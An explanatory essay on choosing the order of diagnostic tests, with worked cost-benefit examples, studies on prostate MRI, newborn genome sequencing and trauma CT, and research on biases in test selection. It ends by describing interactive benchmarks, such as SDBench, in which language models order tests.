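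A doctor who stops after a negative MRI therefore accepts a much higher miss rate than the 2% limit for pulmonary embolism. At a miss rate of 6%, doctors would need to do about 17 biopsies after negative MRIs to find one significant cancer. Accepting the higher rate can be reasonable because a slow-growing cancer usually leaves time for another PSA test, whereas a missed clot can kill within days.

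The Chinese study also suggests a nearly free way to reduce the risk, which is to calculate the PSA density by dividing the PSA level by the prostate volume already measured on the MRI. The researchers propose that men with a negative scan could skip the biopsy if their density is below 0.1. This threshold was chosen using data from 125 men, so it needs to be checked in others before doctors rely on it.

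Doctors have increasingly used MRI before prostate biopsy, according to a study described in *Pre-Prostate Biopsy MRI Use Increased From 2017 to 2026* (Gotkine and Sohrabi, 2026).

### Waiting as a test

Waiting can provide evidence, because some conditions clear up and others get worse. The Stanford doctors relied on this when they biopsied only the women whose swollen nodes persisted. The main drawback of waiting is the harm that delay does to people who are ill.

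In the worked example, suppose that half the patients without the illness recover within a week, while nobody with it does. Waiting a week before the conclusive test would make it unnecessary for 450 of every 1,000 patients, saving an average of 225 per patient. The delay would cost 80 per patient. Waiting therefore has a net value of 445, more than the 300 from doing the conclusive test immediately but less than the 512.5 from starting with the cheap test.

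The doctor could also do the cheap test first, then wait a week before giving the conclusive test to those who test positive. This would add only 14 to the net value. Of the 455 patients who test positive, 180 would recover and avoid the conclusive test, but 95 ill patients would each lose a week of treatment. Under these assumptions, waiting is better than doing the conclusive test at once only when the probability of illness is below about 24%, and a positive cheap test already raises it to 21%.

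Waiting can also help by letting an illness produce clearer symptoms, which may settle the diagnosis without an invasive test. This works only if the symptoms appear before any lasting damage. A spinal infection may become obvious when the patient's legs stop working, but by then it is too late to prevent the paralysis.

Prostate cancer is better suited to waiting. A study in Berlin followed 593 men with suspected cancer for three years after an MRI. According to HealthDay's *Prebiopsy MRI Oncologically Safe for Suspected Prostate Cancer* (2024), 44% of them avoided a biopsy at first and 41% still hadn't had one after three years, so more than nine in ten of the postponed biopsies still hadn't been needed. EMJ's *MRI May Allow Safe Avoidance of Prostate Biopsy in Some Men* reports that 4% of the men with a negative scan whose other signs of risk persisted had significant cancer. The study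 had no comparison group of men who had a biopsy immediately, so it can't show whether waiting made any of those cancers harder to treat.

*Does It Make Sense to Perform Prostate Magnetic Resonance Imaging in Men* argues that two years of stable or falling PSA, with clear repeat scans and no symptoms, is more convincing evidence against significant cancer than a biopsy, which may miss 30% to 40% of cancers. The researchers had a reason to prefer this view, since about half of their patients had no tissue sample to confirm the diagnosis. The argument is still plausible for cancers that would have grown noticeably in two years. It is less convincing for very slow-growing cancers, although missing one of these for two years also does less harm.

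Waiting provides evidence only if someone checks on the patient afterwards. Klotz, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Magnetic Resonance Imaging-Targeted Versus Systematic Prostate Biopsies*, report the two-year results of PRECISE, a Canadian trial similar to PRECISION, with 453 men. They planned a second MRI for every man whose first tests had found no significant cancer. The second scans and any biopsies that followed found significant cancer in four men who had started with MRI and six who had started with a standard biopsy. But only about half of the eligible men in each group had a usable second scan, and the others may have had more or fewer cancers. Outside a trial, even more patients may fail to return.

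## When the conclusive test should come first

In the worked example, postponing the conclusive test is no longer worthwhile once more than about 41% of patients are ill. Between 41% and about 58%, the doctor should go straight to the conclusive test. Above 58%, the doctor should start with the cheap test again, but now treat everyone who tests positive and do the conclusive test on those who test negative. Above 95%, the doctor should treat without testing.

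The table gives the net value of each plan per patient, compared with leaving everyone untreated.

| Pre-test probability | Cheap test, then conclusive test if positive | Conclusive test for everyone | Cheap test, treat if positive, conclusive test if negative | Treat everyone untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1,977.5 | 1,900 | 1,602.5 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 3,442.5 | 3,500 | 3,417.5 | 3,000 |
| 70% | 4,907.5 | 5,100 | 5,232.5 | 5,000 |
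| 90% | 6,372.5 | 6,700 | 7,047.5 | 7,000 |
| 98% | 6,958.5 | 7,340 | 7,773.5 | 7,800 |

When the probability of illness is 50%, a positive result on the cheap test raises it to 70% and a negative result lowers it to 8%. The conclusive test is worth its cost at both probabilities, so running the cheap test first would waste 20. Compared with going straight to the conclusive test, sending home the patients who test negative on the cheap test would lose 57.5 per patient, and treating those who test positive without confirmation would lose 82.5.

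When the probability is between 44% and 56%, neither result of the cheap test can change the next step. Just outside that range, one of the two results could change it, but the gain is too small to cover the test's cost of 20.

At a 70% probability of disease, 785 of every 1,000 patients test positive and skip the conclusive test, which saves an average of 392.5 per patient. The cheap test adds 20 per patient, and treating 120 healthy people by mistake adds an average of 240. False positives did little harm when a positive result only led to another test, but here they are the main cost. Cases the cheap test misses no longer matter, because everyone who tests negative has the conclusive test.

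Cardiologists have used a cruder upper limit. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology recommended diagnosing stable coronary disease without a test if its probability was above 85%. As Böttcher and Felder explain, the usual tests are wrong about 15% of the time, so above 85% a doctor makes fewer mistakes by not testing. This reasoning ignores the cost of the tests and assumes that missing an ill patient is as bad as treating a healthy one. If missing an ill patient were four times as bad, as in the worked example, the same tests would stop being useful above 59%, even if they were free.

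### How delay reverses the order

When the conclusive test should come first, starting with the cheap test wastes at most 20, provided results are immediate and the doctor then makes the best use of the cheap test's result. The same mistake can cost far more when results are delayed.

At a probability of 10%, 9.5% of patients are ill and test positive, so the gain of 212.5 from starting with the cheap test disappears if waiting costs each of them more than 212.5 ÷ 0.095, or about 2,240. That is 28% of the benefit of treatment. In general, the conclusive test should go first when

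loss from waiting per ill patient > gain from postponing ÷ (*p* × *Se*)

provided that it is worth doing at all. The last column of the table assumes that each week of waiting removes 10% of the benefit of treatment.

| Pre-test probability | Gain from starting with the cheap test | Loss per ill patient that reverses the order | Wait that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 212.5 | 2,240 | 20 days |
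| 20% | 145 | 760 | 7 days |
| 30% | 77.5 | 270 | 2.4 days |
| 40% | 10 | 26 | 5.5 hours |

Delay matters more at higher probabilities because more of the waiting patients are ill and the cheap test saves less to begin with. If an illness removed 10% of the benefit every hour instead of every week, a 20-minute wait would be enough to reverse the order at a probability of 30%.

Waiting for a cheap test's result is a reason to do the conclusive test first only if the wait delays the conclusive test. It causes no delay if the result arrives before the hospital's first free appointment for the conclusive test. The doctor can book that appointment on the first day and cancel it if the cheap test is negative.

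### Weak chains, tests that treat and falling prices

A long chain of weak tests can cost more than the test it is meant to avoid. Suppose a conclusive test costs 500, and five error-free tests cost 100 each and each settle 10% of the cases that reach them. Doing the five tests first, and stopping once one settles the case, costs an average of 705 per patient, including the conclusive test for the 59% who still need it. A test that settles 10% of cases saves an average of 50 on the conclusive test, so it is worth doing first only if it costs less than that.

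Delay also reduces the number of cheap tests worth running in a row. At a 10% probability of disease, three cheap tests are better than one if their errors are independent and their results immediate. If each test takes a week and each week of waiting costs an ill patient 800, a single cheap test becomes the best plan, narrowly ahead of two.

Some conclusive tests also provide the treatment. A doctor who finds a polyp during a colonoscopy can remove it in the same session, and a cardiologist who finds a blocked artery during angiography can often open it with a stent. A scan can only find the problem, so the patient needs the procedure as well. If a perfect scan costs *c* and the procedure costs *C*, scanning first costs *c* + *p* × *C*. The procedure should therefore go first when

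*p* > 1 − *c* ÷ *C*

If a scan costs 400 and a procedure costs 1,000, scanning first saves money only when fewer than 60% of patients will still need the procedure. Only about a quarter of the patients in DISCHARGE, the trial of CT before angiography, had obstructive disease, so scanning them first made sense. A patient having a heart attack is much more likely to have a blocked artery, and heart muscle dies while the doctor waits for a scan.

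A fall in price can also make it better to start with the conclusive test. In the worked example, at a probability of 10%, the conclusive test should go first once it costs less than about 110. Running the cheap test first spares 545 of every 1,000 patients the conclusive test, but below that price this saves less than 60 per patient tested, which is what the cheap test and its missed cases cost.

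### Genome sequencing in critically ill newborns

Doctors who suspect a genetic disorder in a sick baby have often ordered tests one after another, each covering a small part of the DNA. Rapid genome sequencing reads nearly all of it, usually along with the parents' DNA, and gives a result in about a week. *Rapid genomic sequencing for genetic disease diagnosis and therapy*, a review, cites a 2018 meta-analysis in which genome sequencing found a diagnosis in 41% of cases, compared with 10% for chromosomal microarrays, which look for missing or extra stretches of DNA.

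In *SeqFirst*, Wenger, Scott and colleagues (2025) tried sequencing as a first test at Seattle Children's Hospital. They offered it to newborns in intensive care unless injury, infection or premature birth fully explained the illness. Of the 126 babies who had the test, 49% received a genetic diagnosis within 90 days, compared with 10% of 114 eligible babies who had only the usual care.

That comparison exaggerates the advantage of the test itself. The second group consisted of babies whose parents declined or whom the researchers missed. Fewer than half of them had any genetic test, and 24% of those tested received a diagnosis.

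Stronger evidence comes from within the first group, whose doctors kept ordering the usual tests. Wenger and colleagues judged that the usual approach would have missed 26 of the 62 diagnoses. In 15 of these cases, the doctors had recorded no suspicion of a genetic condition.

A doctor's suspicion is in effect a cheap test, and here it was a poor one. The doctors requested a genetics consultation for 76% of the babies who turned out to have a genetic diagnosis and for 44% of those who did not. About 29% of the babies for whom they did not request one had a genetic diagnosis. If a 29% chance is enough to justify sequencing, then sequencing is justified whether or not the doctor suspects a genetic condition, so there is no reason to wait for that suspicion.

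The diagnoses led doctors to change treatment for 10 babies and contributed to a shift towards palliative care for 5 of the 22 babies with conditions that often cause early death.

*The NSIGHT1-randomized controlled trial* randomly assigned 65 infants to standard genetic tests with or without rapid genome sequencing. Within 28 days, 31% of those assigned to rapid sequencing had a diagnosis, compared with 3% of the others. The researchers stopped the trial early because it had become hard to treat the benefit of sequencing as an open question. In the comparison group, 24 of the 33 infants had some form of genomic sequencing as part of their standard tests, and five received the rapid test on compassionate grounds. The trial is good evidence that rapid sequencing speeds diagnosis, but a faster diagnosis doesn't always lead to better health.

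Lavelle, Maron and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Genome Sequencing Compared to a Gene Panel in Critically Ill Infants*, examined costs and health over the first year of life. They used data from GEMINI, a study in which 400 infants had both a genome test and a panel covering 1,722 genes. The genome test cost $12,297 and diagnosed 49% of infants, while the panel cost $2,449 and diagnosed 27%. Neither early testing nor a diagnosis significantly affected quality-adjusted life-years, so the researchers compared only costs. They estimated that starting with the genome test saves $158,592 per infant compared with starting with the panel.

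This estimate is probably much too high. The average hospital stay cost $295,835 and lasted 61 days, or about $4,870 a day, so the claimed saving equals the cost of 33 days in hospital, but the panel's median time to a result was only 4.2 days. The estimate compares infants tested within a week of admission with those tested later, and nobody assigned them at random. A baby who goes home within a week can't have a late test in hospital, so the late group contains only stays of more than a week. Lavelle and colleagues adjusted for factors such as birth weight, but this doesn't remove the problem. Early testing was also associated with lower costs whether or not it produced a diagnosis, which would be surprising if the saving came mainly from finding the cause.

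Other evidence suggests a smaller benefit. Dias, More and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosis Through Whole Genome Sequencing and Care Utilization in Children*, cite short-term savings of more than $14,000 per infant in a Californian programme. But in their own study of 270 British children who had all had genome sequencing, those with a diagnosis had a median of 37 hospital admissions, compared with 22 for the rest. The children with a diagnosis were probably sicker, so the difference doesn't show that testing raised costs, but it is a reason not to assume that a diagnosis will reduce later care.

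In ordinary practice, much of the delay may come before the laboratory receives a sample. *Quality improvement initiative to optimize use of rapid genomic sequencing* describes an intensive care unit that raised the share of eligible infants who had the test from 37% to 54%. The median time from the genetics consultation to the result fell from 32 days to 27, still several times as long as the test usually takes.

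There is therefore a strong case for sequencing first to get a quick diagnosis, but a weaker one for doing it to save large sums. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics recommends exome or genome sequencing as a first or second test for children with several birth defects or a suspected genetic cause, according to *Genomic Sequencing in Neonatal Encephalopathy and Suspected Hypoxic–Ischaemic Encephalopathy*.

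### Running tests in parallel

A doctor who can't afford to wait for one result before ordering the next test can order both at once. Let *q* be the chance that the second test will be needed after the first. Compared with a sequence, running both at once has

- extra cost = (1 − *q*) × cost of the second test
- average time saved = *q* × duration of the shorter test

Running tests in parallel makes sense when the time saved is worth more than the extra cost. This is most likely when the first test is seldom conclusive, the second is cheap, and waiting is dangerous.

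The GEMINI figures allow a comparison of three plans, treating the median times as averages.

| Plan | Average cost of tests | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, then genome if there is no diagnosis | $11,426 | 8.7 days |
| Genome only | $12,297 | 6.1 days |
| Both at once | $14,746 | 5.6 days |

Based on test prices alone, the panel should go first because it saves $871 per infant. But it adds about two and a half days, so the genome test should go first if each day of delay costs more than about $340. That is only 7% of the cost of a day in hospital, so the genome test should go first even if each day's wait lengthens the stay by just two hours. If its price fell below about $9,070, it should go first even if delay cost nothing.

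Running the panel and the genome test at the same time is harder to justify. It is three days faster than running them in sequence, but most of that gain comes from starting the genome test immediately. It costs $2,449 more than the genome test alone and saves only half a day on average. Each day saved therefore costs almost as much as a day in hospital, before counting the few extra diagnoses that the panel finds.

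In the worked example, giving every patient both tests at once would cost 520, and the conclusive result would make the cheap test redundant. The cheap test is worth adding only if its result comes sooner and lets the doctor do something useful in the meantime, such as starting treatment.

Parallel testing costs nothing extra when the doctor will need both results anyway. Böttcher and Felder describe a majority rule for three tests, in which the doctor treats a patient after two positive results and uses the third test only if the first two disagree. Every patient needs the first two tests, so there is no reason to delay the second unless one interferes with the other.

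Doctors may also run an old and a new test together while they learn whether to rely on the new one. In *Nanopore long-read sequencing for the critically ill facilitates ultrarapid diagnostics*, a Dutch hospital did this for 26 critically ill patients. The new genome test took 5.3 days on average, compared with 18.4 for the standard genetic tests, and gave a diagnosis in 11 patients. Waiting for the standard results would have delayed the start of sequencing by more than two weeks.

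### Whole-body CT after a severe injury

When a patient arrives after a serious crash or fall, delay is measured in minutes. Doctors traditionally start with X-rays and an ultrasound, then do CT scans of the body regions that seem to need them. The alternative is an immediate CT scan from head to pelvis.

*Immediate total-body CT scanning versus conventional imaging and selective CT scanning* (Sierink, Treskes and colleagues, 2016) describes REACT-2, a randomized trial that compared the two approaches at four Dutch hospitals and one Swiss hospital. The trial included adults with unstable vital signs, suspected life-threatening injuries or severe injuries.

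| | Immediate whole-body CT | Selective scans |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 541 | 542 |
| Died in hospital | 16% | 16% |
| Median time to end of imaging | 30 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Median time to diagnosis of life-threatening injuries | 50 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Hospital costs per patient | €24,967 | €26,995 |
| Readmitted within six months | 17% | 11% |

Giving every patient a whole-body scan led to a diagnosis eight minutes sooner but did not reduce deaths. The difference in costs between the two groups could be due to chance. The median radiation dose was almost the same in both groups, but 45% of the patients in the selective group received less than the lowest dose from a whole-body scan.

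The trial can't rule out a modest effect on survival, because its results are compatible with a death rate from about four percentage points lower to five points higher with immediate CT. In the selective group, 46% of patients also ended up with scans of every body region, so for them the two approaches differed mainly in timing. If an hour's delay removed 10% of the benefit of treatment, an eight-minute delay would remove little more than 1%, which is far too small for a trial of this size to detect.

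A German guideline, *Imaging strategies for patients with multiple and/or severe injuries*, nevertheless recommends prompt whole-body CT for severely injured patients. It criticizes REACT-2 because 73% of all patients eventually had a whole-body scan and only two thirds had severe injuries. It relies instead on registry studies, including one of 16,719 patients in which 17.4% of those who had an initial whole-body scan died, compared with 21.4% of the others.

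Registry comparisons also have a serious weakness, because doctors may not scan the patients closest to death. *Whole-Body Computed Tomography (WBCT) for the initial assessment of trauma patients* notes that differences in injury severity and hospital practice may still affect these studies. Adjusting for severity may not solve the problem, since a full scan can find minor injuries that a selective one misses. Recording those injuries makes the patient seem more severely hurt, so survival looks more impressive. This might be why 67% of the immediate CT group in REACT-2 counted as severely injured, compared with 61% of the selective group, though chance could also explain the difference.

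The guideline also cites more direct evidence on test order, from a study of 8,020 severely injured patients who all had whole-body CT. About half had ordinary X-rays first. The ratio of actual to expected deaths was almost the same in both groups, at 0.85 for those who had X-rays first and 0.86 for the others. A few quick X-rays before the scan therefore seem to do little harm, at least on average.

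The cheap tests can't replace CT in these patients. In one study in the guideline, for example, ultrasound detected free fluid in the abdomen with a sensitivity of 42.9% and a specificity of 98.4%. If the probability of bleeding is 10%, a negative result lowers it only to 6%, so the patient still needs a CT scan. A positive result raises it to 75%, which could be enough to take a patient in severe shock straight to surgery. This is one reason the guideline keeps ultrasound at the start. It advises against whole-body CT for patients whose systolic blood pressure is below 60 or who need immediate surgery or resuscitation.

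*Cost-effectiveness of immediate total-body CT in patients with severe trauma*, a later analysis of REACT-2, recommends immediate CT for people with several severe injuries or a brain injury. Doctors can't apply this advice directly, because the score that identifies people with several severe injuries is calculated only at discharge. Sierink and colleagues suggest the more practical rule of using whole-body CT when the patient is likely to need scans of several regions anyway. In that case, choosing the regions one at a time saves little radiation and adds delay.

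### When the conclusive test is wrong

The case for going straight to a conclusive test is weaker in practice because the result may not settle the matter. Real tests are subject to sampling errors, such as a badly placed biopsy needle, and to errors of interpretation. In Seattle, the laboratory reported genetic variants in 85 babies, but the doctors decided that the variants explained the illness in only 62. Another team might have judged some of those cases differently.

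Every infant in GEMINI had both tests, so the genome test's error rate can be measured. The panel found nine diagnoses that the genome test missed. Together the tests diagnosed about 205 infants, so the genome test missed at least 4% of them. The true error rate may be higher, because the panel could detect misses only in the genes it covered.

Even an error rate this low can remove most of the reason to start with the conclusive test. The table shows how the worked example changes if that test misses some ill patients but never gives a false positive.

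| Ill patients missed by the conclusive test | Probabilities at which it should go first |
|---|---|
| 0% | 41% to 58% |
| 2% | 42% to 51% |
| 4% | 42% to 44% |
| 5% or more | None |

When the probability of illness is 50% and the conclusive test misses 4% of cases, giving everyone the conclusive test has a net value of 3,340. Treating everyone with a positive cheap test and giving the rest the conclusive test has a net value of 3,410. The second plan is better because most ill patients are treated without first taking a test that might wrongly clear them. When the probability is 10%, the errors barely affect the choice, because starting with the cheap test is better by about the same margin with or without them.

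Whole-body CT misses more than this. The German guideline cites a study of 982 patients in which the scan's sensitivity was 85% to 92%. Speed may still justify doing it first, but doctors should keep examining a patient who is getting worse, even if the scan is clear.

Errors in a conclusive test can also make a cheap test look worse than it is. Suppose researchers measure the cheap test's specificity in a group where half the patients are ill, using a conclusive test that misses 4% of the ill patients. Most of the missed patients test positive on the cheap test, and the researchers wrongly count these results as false positives. The cheap test's specificity then appears to be 58% when it is actually 60%.

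Doctors can reduce the harm from a missed diagnosis by testing again after a negative result. In GEMINI, giving the panel only to infants with no diagnosis from the genome test would have cost about $55,000 per extra diagnosis. Doctors can also reanalyze the same genetic data. Simotas, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency of Rapid Whole-Genome Sequencing in Pediatric Intensive Care Units*, found a genetic cause in 19 of 52 patients in New Jersey and offered those with negative or uncertain results a reanalysis every two years. A later reading may succeed because researchers add about 300 newly discovered genetic disorders to the main catalogue each year.

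## How people order tests

The best order depends on probabilities, costs and losses that few people calculate. The motorcycle mechanics used their own methods and matched the best order in only three of ten comparisons. Psychologists have studied similar choices using invented diseases, islands and plankton, because they can work out exactly how useful each test is when they make up the scenario.

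### Confirmation and certainty

Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, asked people about fictitious diseases. In one problem, a patient has "globoma" (80% chance), "popitis" (10%) or "flapemia" (10%). Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. A scan is always positive in popitis, always negative in flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative in globoma. Many participants wanted the scan even if it was expensive.

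Of 100 such patients, 50 test positive and 50 test negative, and 40 in each group have globoma. The probability of globoma is 80% whatever the result, so the doctor should treat for globoma in both cases and the scan's value of information is zero. The scan does reduce uncertainty from 0.92 to 0.72 bits of entropy, but only about which of the two less likely diseases the patient might have. Psychologists call the preference for such tests information bias.

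Baron and colleagues also studied congruence, the habit of choosing a test because it would probably be positive if the favoured hypothesis were true. This habit ignores how often the test would be positive if the hypothesis were false. Suppose a doctor suspects flu. If 90% of flu patients have a fever, but so do 80% of patients with the main alternative, finding a fever has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. A symptom that occurs in 50% of flu patients and 5% of the others has a ratio of 10. Its absence is about as informative as the absence of fever. The second symptom is therefore the better one to ask about, even though fewer flu patients have it.

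A third habit is overvaluing certainty. People prefer a test that might give a certain answer over one that would lead to more correct diagnoses.

### Evidence about only one hypothesis

Four psychologists at Bowling Green State University described a related error in 1979 and named it pseudodiagnosticity. People deciding between two hypotheses often collect several facts about one instead of comparing both on the same fact.

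Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, asked students to imagine finding a pot on the seabed. It has a wide mouth and a curved handle, and comes from one of two islands. The students could uncover two of these four percentages before deciding which:

| Share of pots with | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| A wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
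| A curved handle | 52% | 58% |

A student who uncovers both figures for Coral Island learns that most of its pots look like this one, and will probably choose Coral. But both features are more common on Shell Island, as uncovering either row would have shown.

In the 1979 experiment, the great majority of participants chose the wrong pair of figures. Medical training doesn't seem to prevent the error, since Kern and Doherty found that 83% of 65 senior medical students made it.

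The 1981 experiment tested two remedies on 167 students, who each judged four pots. After each pot, all the students learned whether they had named the right island. One group also had to uncover a third figure each time, which always completed a row.

| Students who chose a useful pair | First pot | Fourth pot |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 20% | 33% |
| Feedback and a third figure | 26% | 71% |

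Feedback alone helped little, because students who chose the wrong figures often named the right island by luck. On the third pot, 41 students in the feedback-only group chose a useless pair and still named the right island, and all 41 chose a useless pair again on the fourth. Doctors can learn bad habits in the same way, since a correct diagnosis seems to justify whatever tests came before it.

Crupi, Tentori and Lombardi (2009), in *Pseudodiagnosticity Revisited*, argue that the usual choices are not a reasoning error at all. Figures from one island can be informative to someone who has a rough idea of what to expect from the other. Suppose that every percentage from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that the four figures are independent of one another, as are the two features within each island. If *x* and *y* are the two figures a student uncovers, written as fractions, the chance of naming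 the right island is

- one feature on both islands: average of max(*x*, *y*) = 66.7%
- both features on one island: 2 × average of max(*x* × *y*, ¼) = 68.0%

The ¼ is the average chance that a pot from the other island has both features. Under these assumptions, the supposedly useless pair is slightly better.

This defence works only if the figures for the two islands are unrelated. In the 1981 experiment they were close together, so 61% for Coral Island mostly meant that wide mouths were common on both islands. Many symptoms are also common across diseases. Fever, for example, is common in flu, but also in most of the infections a doctor might mistake for flu. In such cases the doctor does need to compare how common the symptom is in each disease.

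### Which measure people follow

Ranking tests by entropy, by certainty or by the chance of a correct diagnosis can put a different test first. *Experience matters* (Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment designed to find out which of these criteria people follow. The researchers asked 129 students to sort pictures of invented plankton into two species. The species differed in how often they had certain features, such as a yellow eye or a dark claw, and 70% of the specimens belonged to species A.

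The students learned by sorting one specimen after another, with immediate feedback. This took most of them many hundreds of attempts. The 113 who mastered the task then had to sort specimens after uncovering only one feature, which they chose themselves. The researchers had used a computer to find probabilities for which the measures disagreed strongly. In one version, the choice was as follows:

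| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses after seeing it | 77% | 70% |
| Uncertainty removed | 0.14 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Chance of knowing the species for certain | 7% | 40% |

Feature 2 does better on both entropy and certainty, but it is useless for sorting. It sometimes proves that a specimen belongs to species A, which the student should guess anyway.

In this version, 82% of the students preferred feature 1. In another, students chose between a feature that allowed 95% correct guesses but never certainty, and one that gave certainty 40% of the time but only 70% correct guesses. All but one of 29 students preferred the first. Most people therefore chose the feature that led to the most correct guesses, which also has the highest value of information when all mistakes are equally bad.

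The results were very different when the researchers described the probabilities in writing. The same students, and 85 others, read percentages equivalent to those in the plankton task and ranked the features by usefulness. Only 27% preferred feature 1 in the version shown in the table. A student's choice in one task did not predict their choice in the other. Experiments that state probabilities as percentages may therefore reveal little about how people choose tests in situations they know well.

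Certainty still appealed to some students. In a follow-up version where only the less useful feature could give a certain answer, 6 of 20 chose it.

A doctor has seen hundreds of patients with common complaints but perhaps only one or two with a spinal infection, and often never learns what happened to the people sent home. For rare diseases, doctors have to rely on percentages from books, and the students did badly when they had to rely on percentages.

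The plankton task also had no costs, and every mistake was equally bad. Later research suggests that people may keep maximizing correct guesses even when that is the wrong goal. For the patient with back pain described earlier, a test for muscle strain would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis from 60% to 99%, while the far more valuable test for spinal infection would raise it only to 61%.

### What laboratory tasks leave out

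One objection to these experiments is that they leave out what makes the order in which a doctor runs tests sensible, such as prices, delays and the chance to try a treatment and see whether it works. In a real clinic, the scan in the globoma problem would be useful if treatment for globoma failed, because it would show which of the other two diseases to treat next.

This could be a good reason to scan, but not to scan first. Treating everyone for globoma and scanning only those who don't improve would require 20 scans per 100 patients instead of 100. Scanning everyone at the start makes sense only if the scan is very cheap or the delay after a failed treatment is dangerous.

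The island task may also differ from medicine because its goal is to find a cause. According to *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012), earlier research suggests that people compare hypotheses more readily when they have to choose between two courses of action. Doctors usually order tests to make that kind of choice.

More realistic tasks have produced weaker biases. In three experiments from *Primacy, Congruence and Confidence in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, 224 medical students read descriptions of patients with mental health problems and chose follow-up questions. The researchers found only some indication of a weak congruence bias, and the order in which the students read about the symptoms made no clear difference.

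Kern and Doherty's figure of 83% therefore probably overstates how often doctors make this mistake with real patients. But case descriptions also leave out costs and delays, and errors are harder to detect in realistic cases because several different questions may be reasonable. So a weak effect in such a study doesn't show that doctors order tests well.

### The pursuit of certainty

The physician Jerome Kassirer (1989) argued in *Our stubborn quest for diagnostic certainty* that the main problem is that doctors order too many tests because uncertainty makes them uncomfortable. No number of tests can give absolute certainty, and each additional test adds to the patient's risk. He also warned that "more tests do not necessarily produce more certainty", since any of them can give a false result.

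In the worked example, the conclusive test costs 100 more than it is worth when the probability of illness is 80%, so a doctor who orders it anyway is spending 100 per patient on certainty. That could be reasonable if the patient values the certainty at 100 or more. It is harder to justify if the certainty only reassures the doctor, because the patient has to undergo the needle or the radiation, or pay the bill.

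Kassirer's article was a commentary, so it didn't measure how much testing the desire for certainty causes. Thirty years later, Bobbio's *In praise of "Our stubborn quest for diagnostic certainty"* (2019) agreed with him but listed many other causes, including pressure from patients, fear of complaints, financial incentives and ignorance of how accurate the tests are.

Unneeded tests are common. In the Medicare study of cataract surgery, 11% of patients had an ECG that would not improve the outcome. Zhi, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing*, combined 42 studies and found that about 21% of laboratory tests were unnecessary. But they also found that doctors failed to order about 45% of the tests that patients should have had. A desire for certainty can't easily explain the missing tests. Many doctors seem to order the wrong tests rather than too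 many.

### Liability, queues and patients' wishes

A doctor can order an unneeded test without making an error of judgement. In the worked example, a patient with a negative result on the cheap test has a 0.9% chance of being ill, and the conclusive test is worth only 73. If a missed case would also cost the doctor 10,000 in legal trouble, ordering the conclusive test saves the doctor an average of 92, while the patient or an insurer pays the 500 for it. The test is still a waste overall, because its combined benefit of 165 is less than its price.

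Van Boven, Dijksterhuis and Lamberts (1997), in *Defensive Testing in Dutch Family Practice*, tried to separate defensive tests from ordinary ones. They asked 16 family physicians to keep records for a year, and counted a test as defensive if the physician clearly departed from their usual behaviour and from good practice to prevent complaints or criticism. Under this definition, a physician who wrongly believes a test is necessary is not being defensive. The method's weakness is that it relies on physicians to recognize and report their own motives.

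One way to avoid this problem is to compare patients who can sue with patients who can't. In the United States, active-duty soldiers treated at military hospitals cannot sue for malpractice, but their families can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate that removing the threat of a lawsuit lowers spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. That figure includes treatment as well as tests. It suggests that liability matters but can't explain most unneeded care.

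A sensible order can look careless when a doctor books a scan early because of a waiting list and plans to cancel it if a blood test is negative. For a patient who lives hours from the hospital, doing two tests in one visit may be better than doing them in the cheapest order. Hospital records list which tests a doctor ordered and when, but often not these reasons.

Patients' wishes can also change which test should come first. A patient who dreads a biopsy may reasonably prefer a less accurate scan, and one who is too worried to sleep may prefer the biopsy at once. These preferences should count as part of each test's burden. But if a patient wants a scan because they believe it never misses anything, the doctor should correct that belief before agreeing.

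The causes need different remedies. Better information can help a doctor who misjudges a test, but it won't change the behaviour of one who understands the test but fears a lawsuit.

### Showing doctors the price

One inexpensive remedy is to show doctors the price of a test on the screen where they order it. Feldman, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Providing Fee Data on Laboratory Test Ordering*, tried this at Johns Hopkins Hospital. They randomly divided 61 laboratory tests into two groups and showed the prices of only one group for six months. Compared with the same months a year earlier, orders for tests with displayed prices fell by 8.6%, while orders for the others rose by 5.6%.

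A larger trial did not confirm the benefit. Sedrak, Myers and colleagues (2017) displayed prices for half of 60 groups of laboratory tests at three Philadelphia hospitals for a year. Their study covered about 98,500 patients, including those from the year before prices were displayed. Displaying prices did not significantly change how many tests doctors ordered, and the results were not compatible with an important fall.

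The Philadelphia result is probably the better guide to what other hospitals should expect, because the trial was larger and lasted longer. It is also easy to explain, because most laboratory tests are cheap, the doctor doesn't pay for them, and an extra test on blood already drawn causes the patient no more discomfort.

Even if seeing prices did change what doctors ordered, their choices wouldn't always improve. In the worked example, prices of 20 and 500 would encourage a doctor to start with the cheap test. That is right when the probability of illness is 10%, but at 50% the doctor should go straight to the conclusive test. Also showing the probability of illness after each possible result would help the doctor see whether the cheap test could change the next step.

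## How language models order tests

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can choose diagnostic tests. Interactive benchmarks can show whether they order the right ones, unlike the many studies that give a model a complete case and ask for the diagnosis. In an interactive benchmark, the model starts with a short description of a patient, such as their age and main complaint. At each step it asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. A separate program holds the patient's file, releases only what the model requests and adds up the price.

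### Hard cases from a medical journal

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes SDBench, a benchmark that Microsoft built from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects cases partly for their difficulty. The model being tested requests information from a second model, the gatekeeper, which answers using the full case file. If the file doesn't mention a test, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's answers and found eight questionable ones, none of which gave away the diagnosis.

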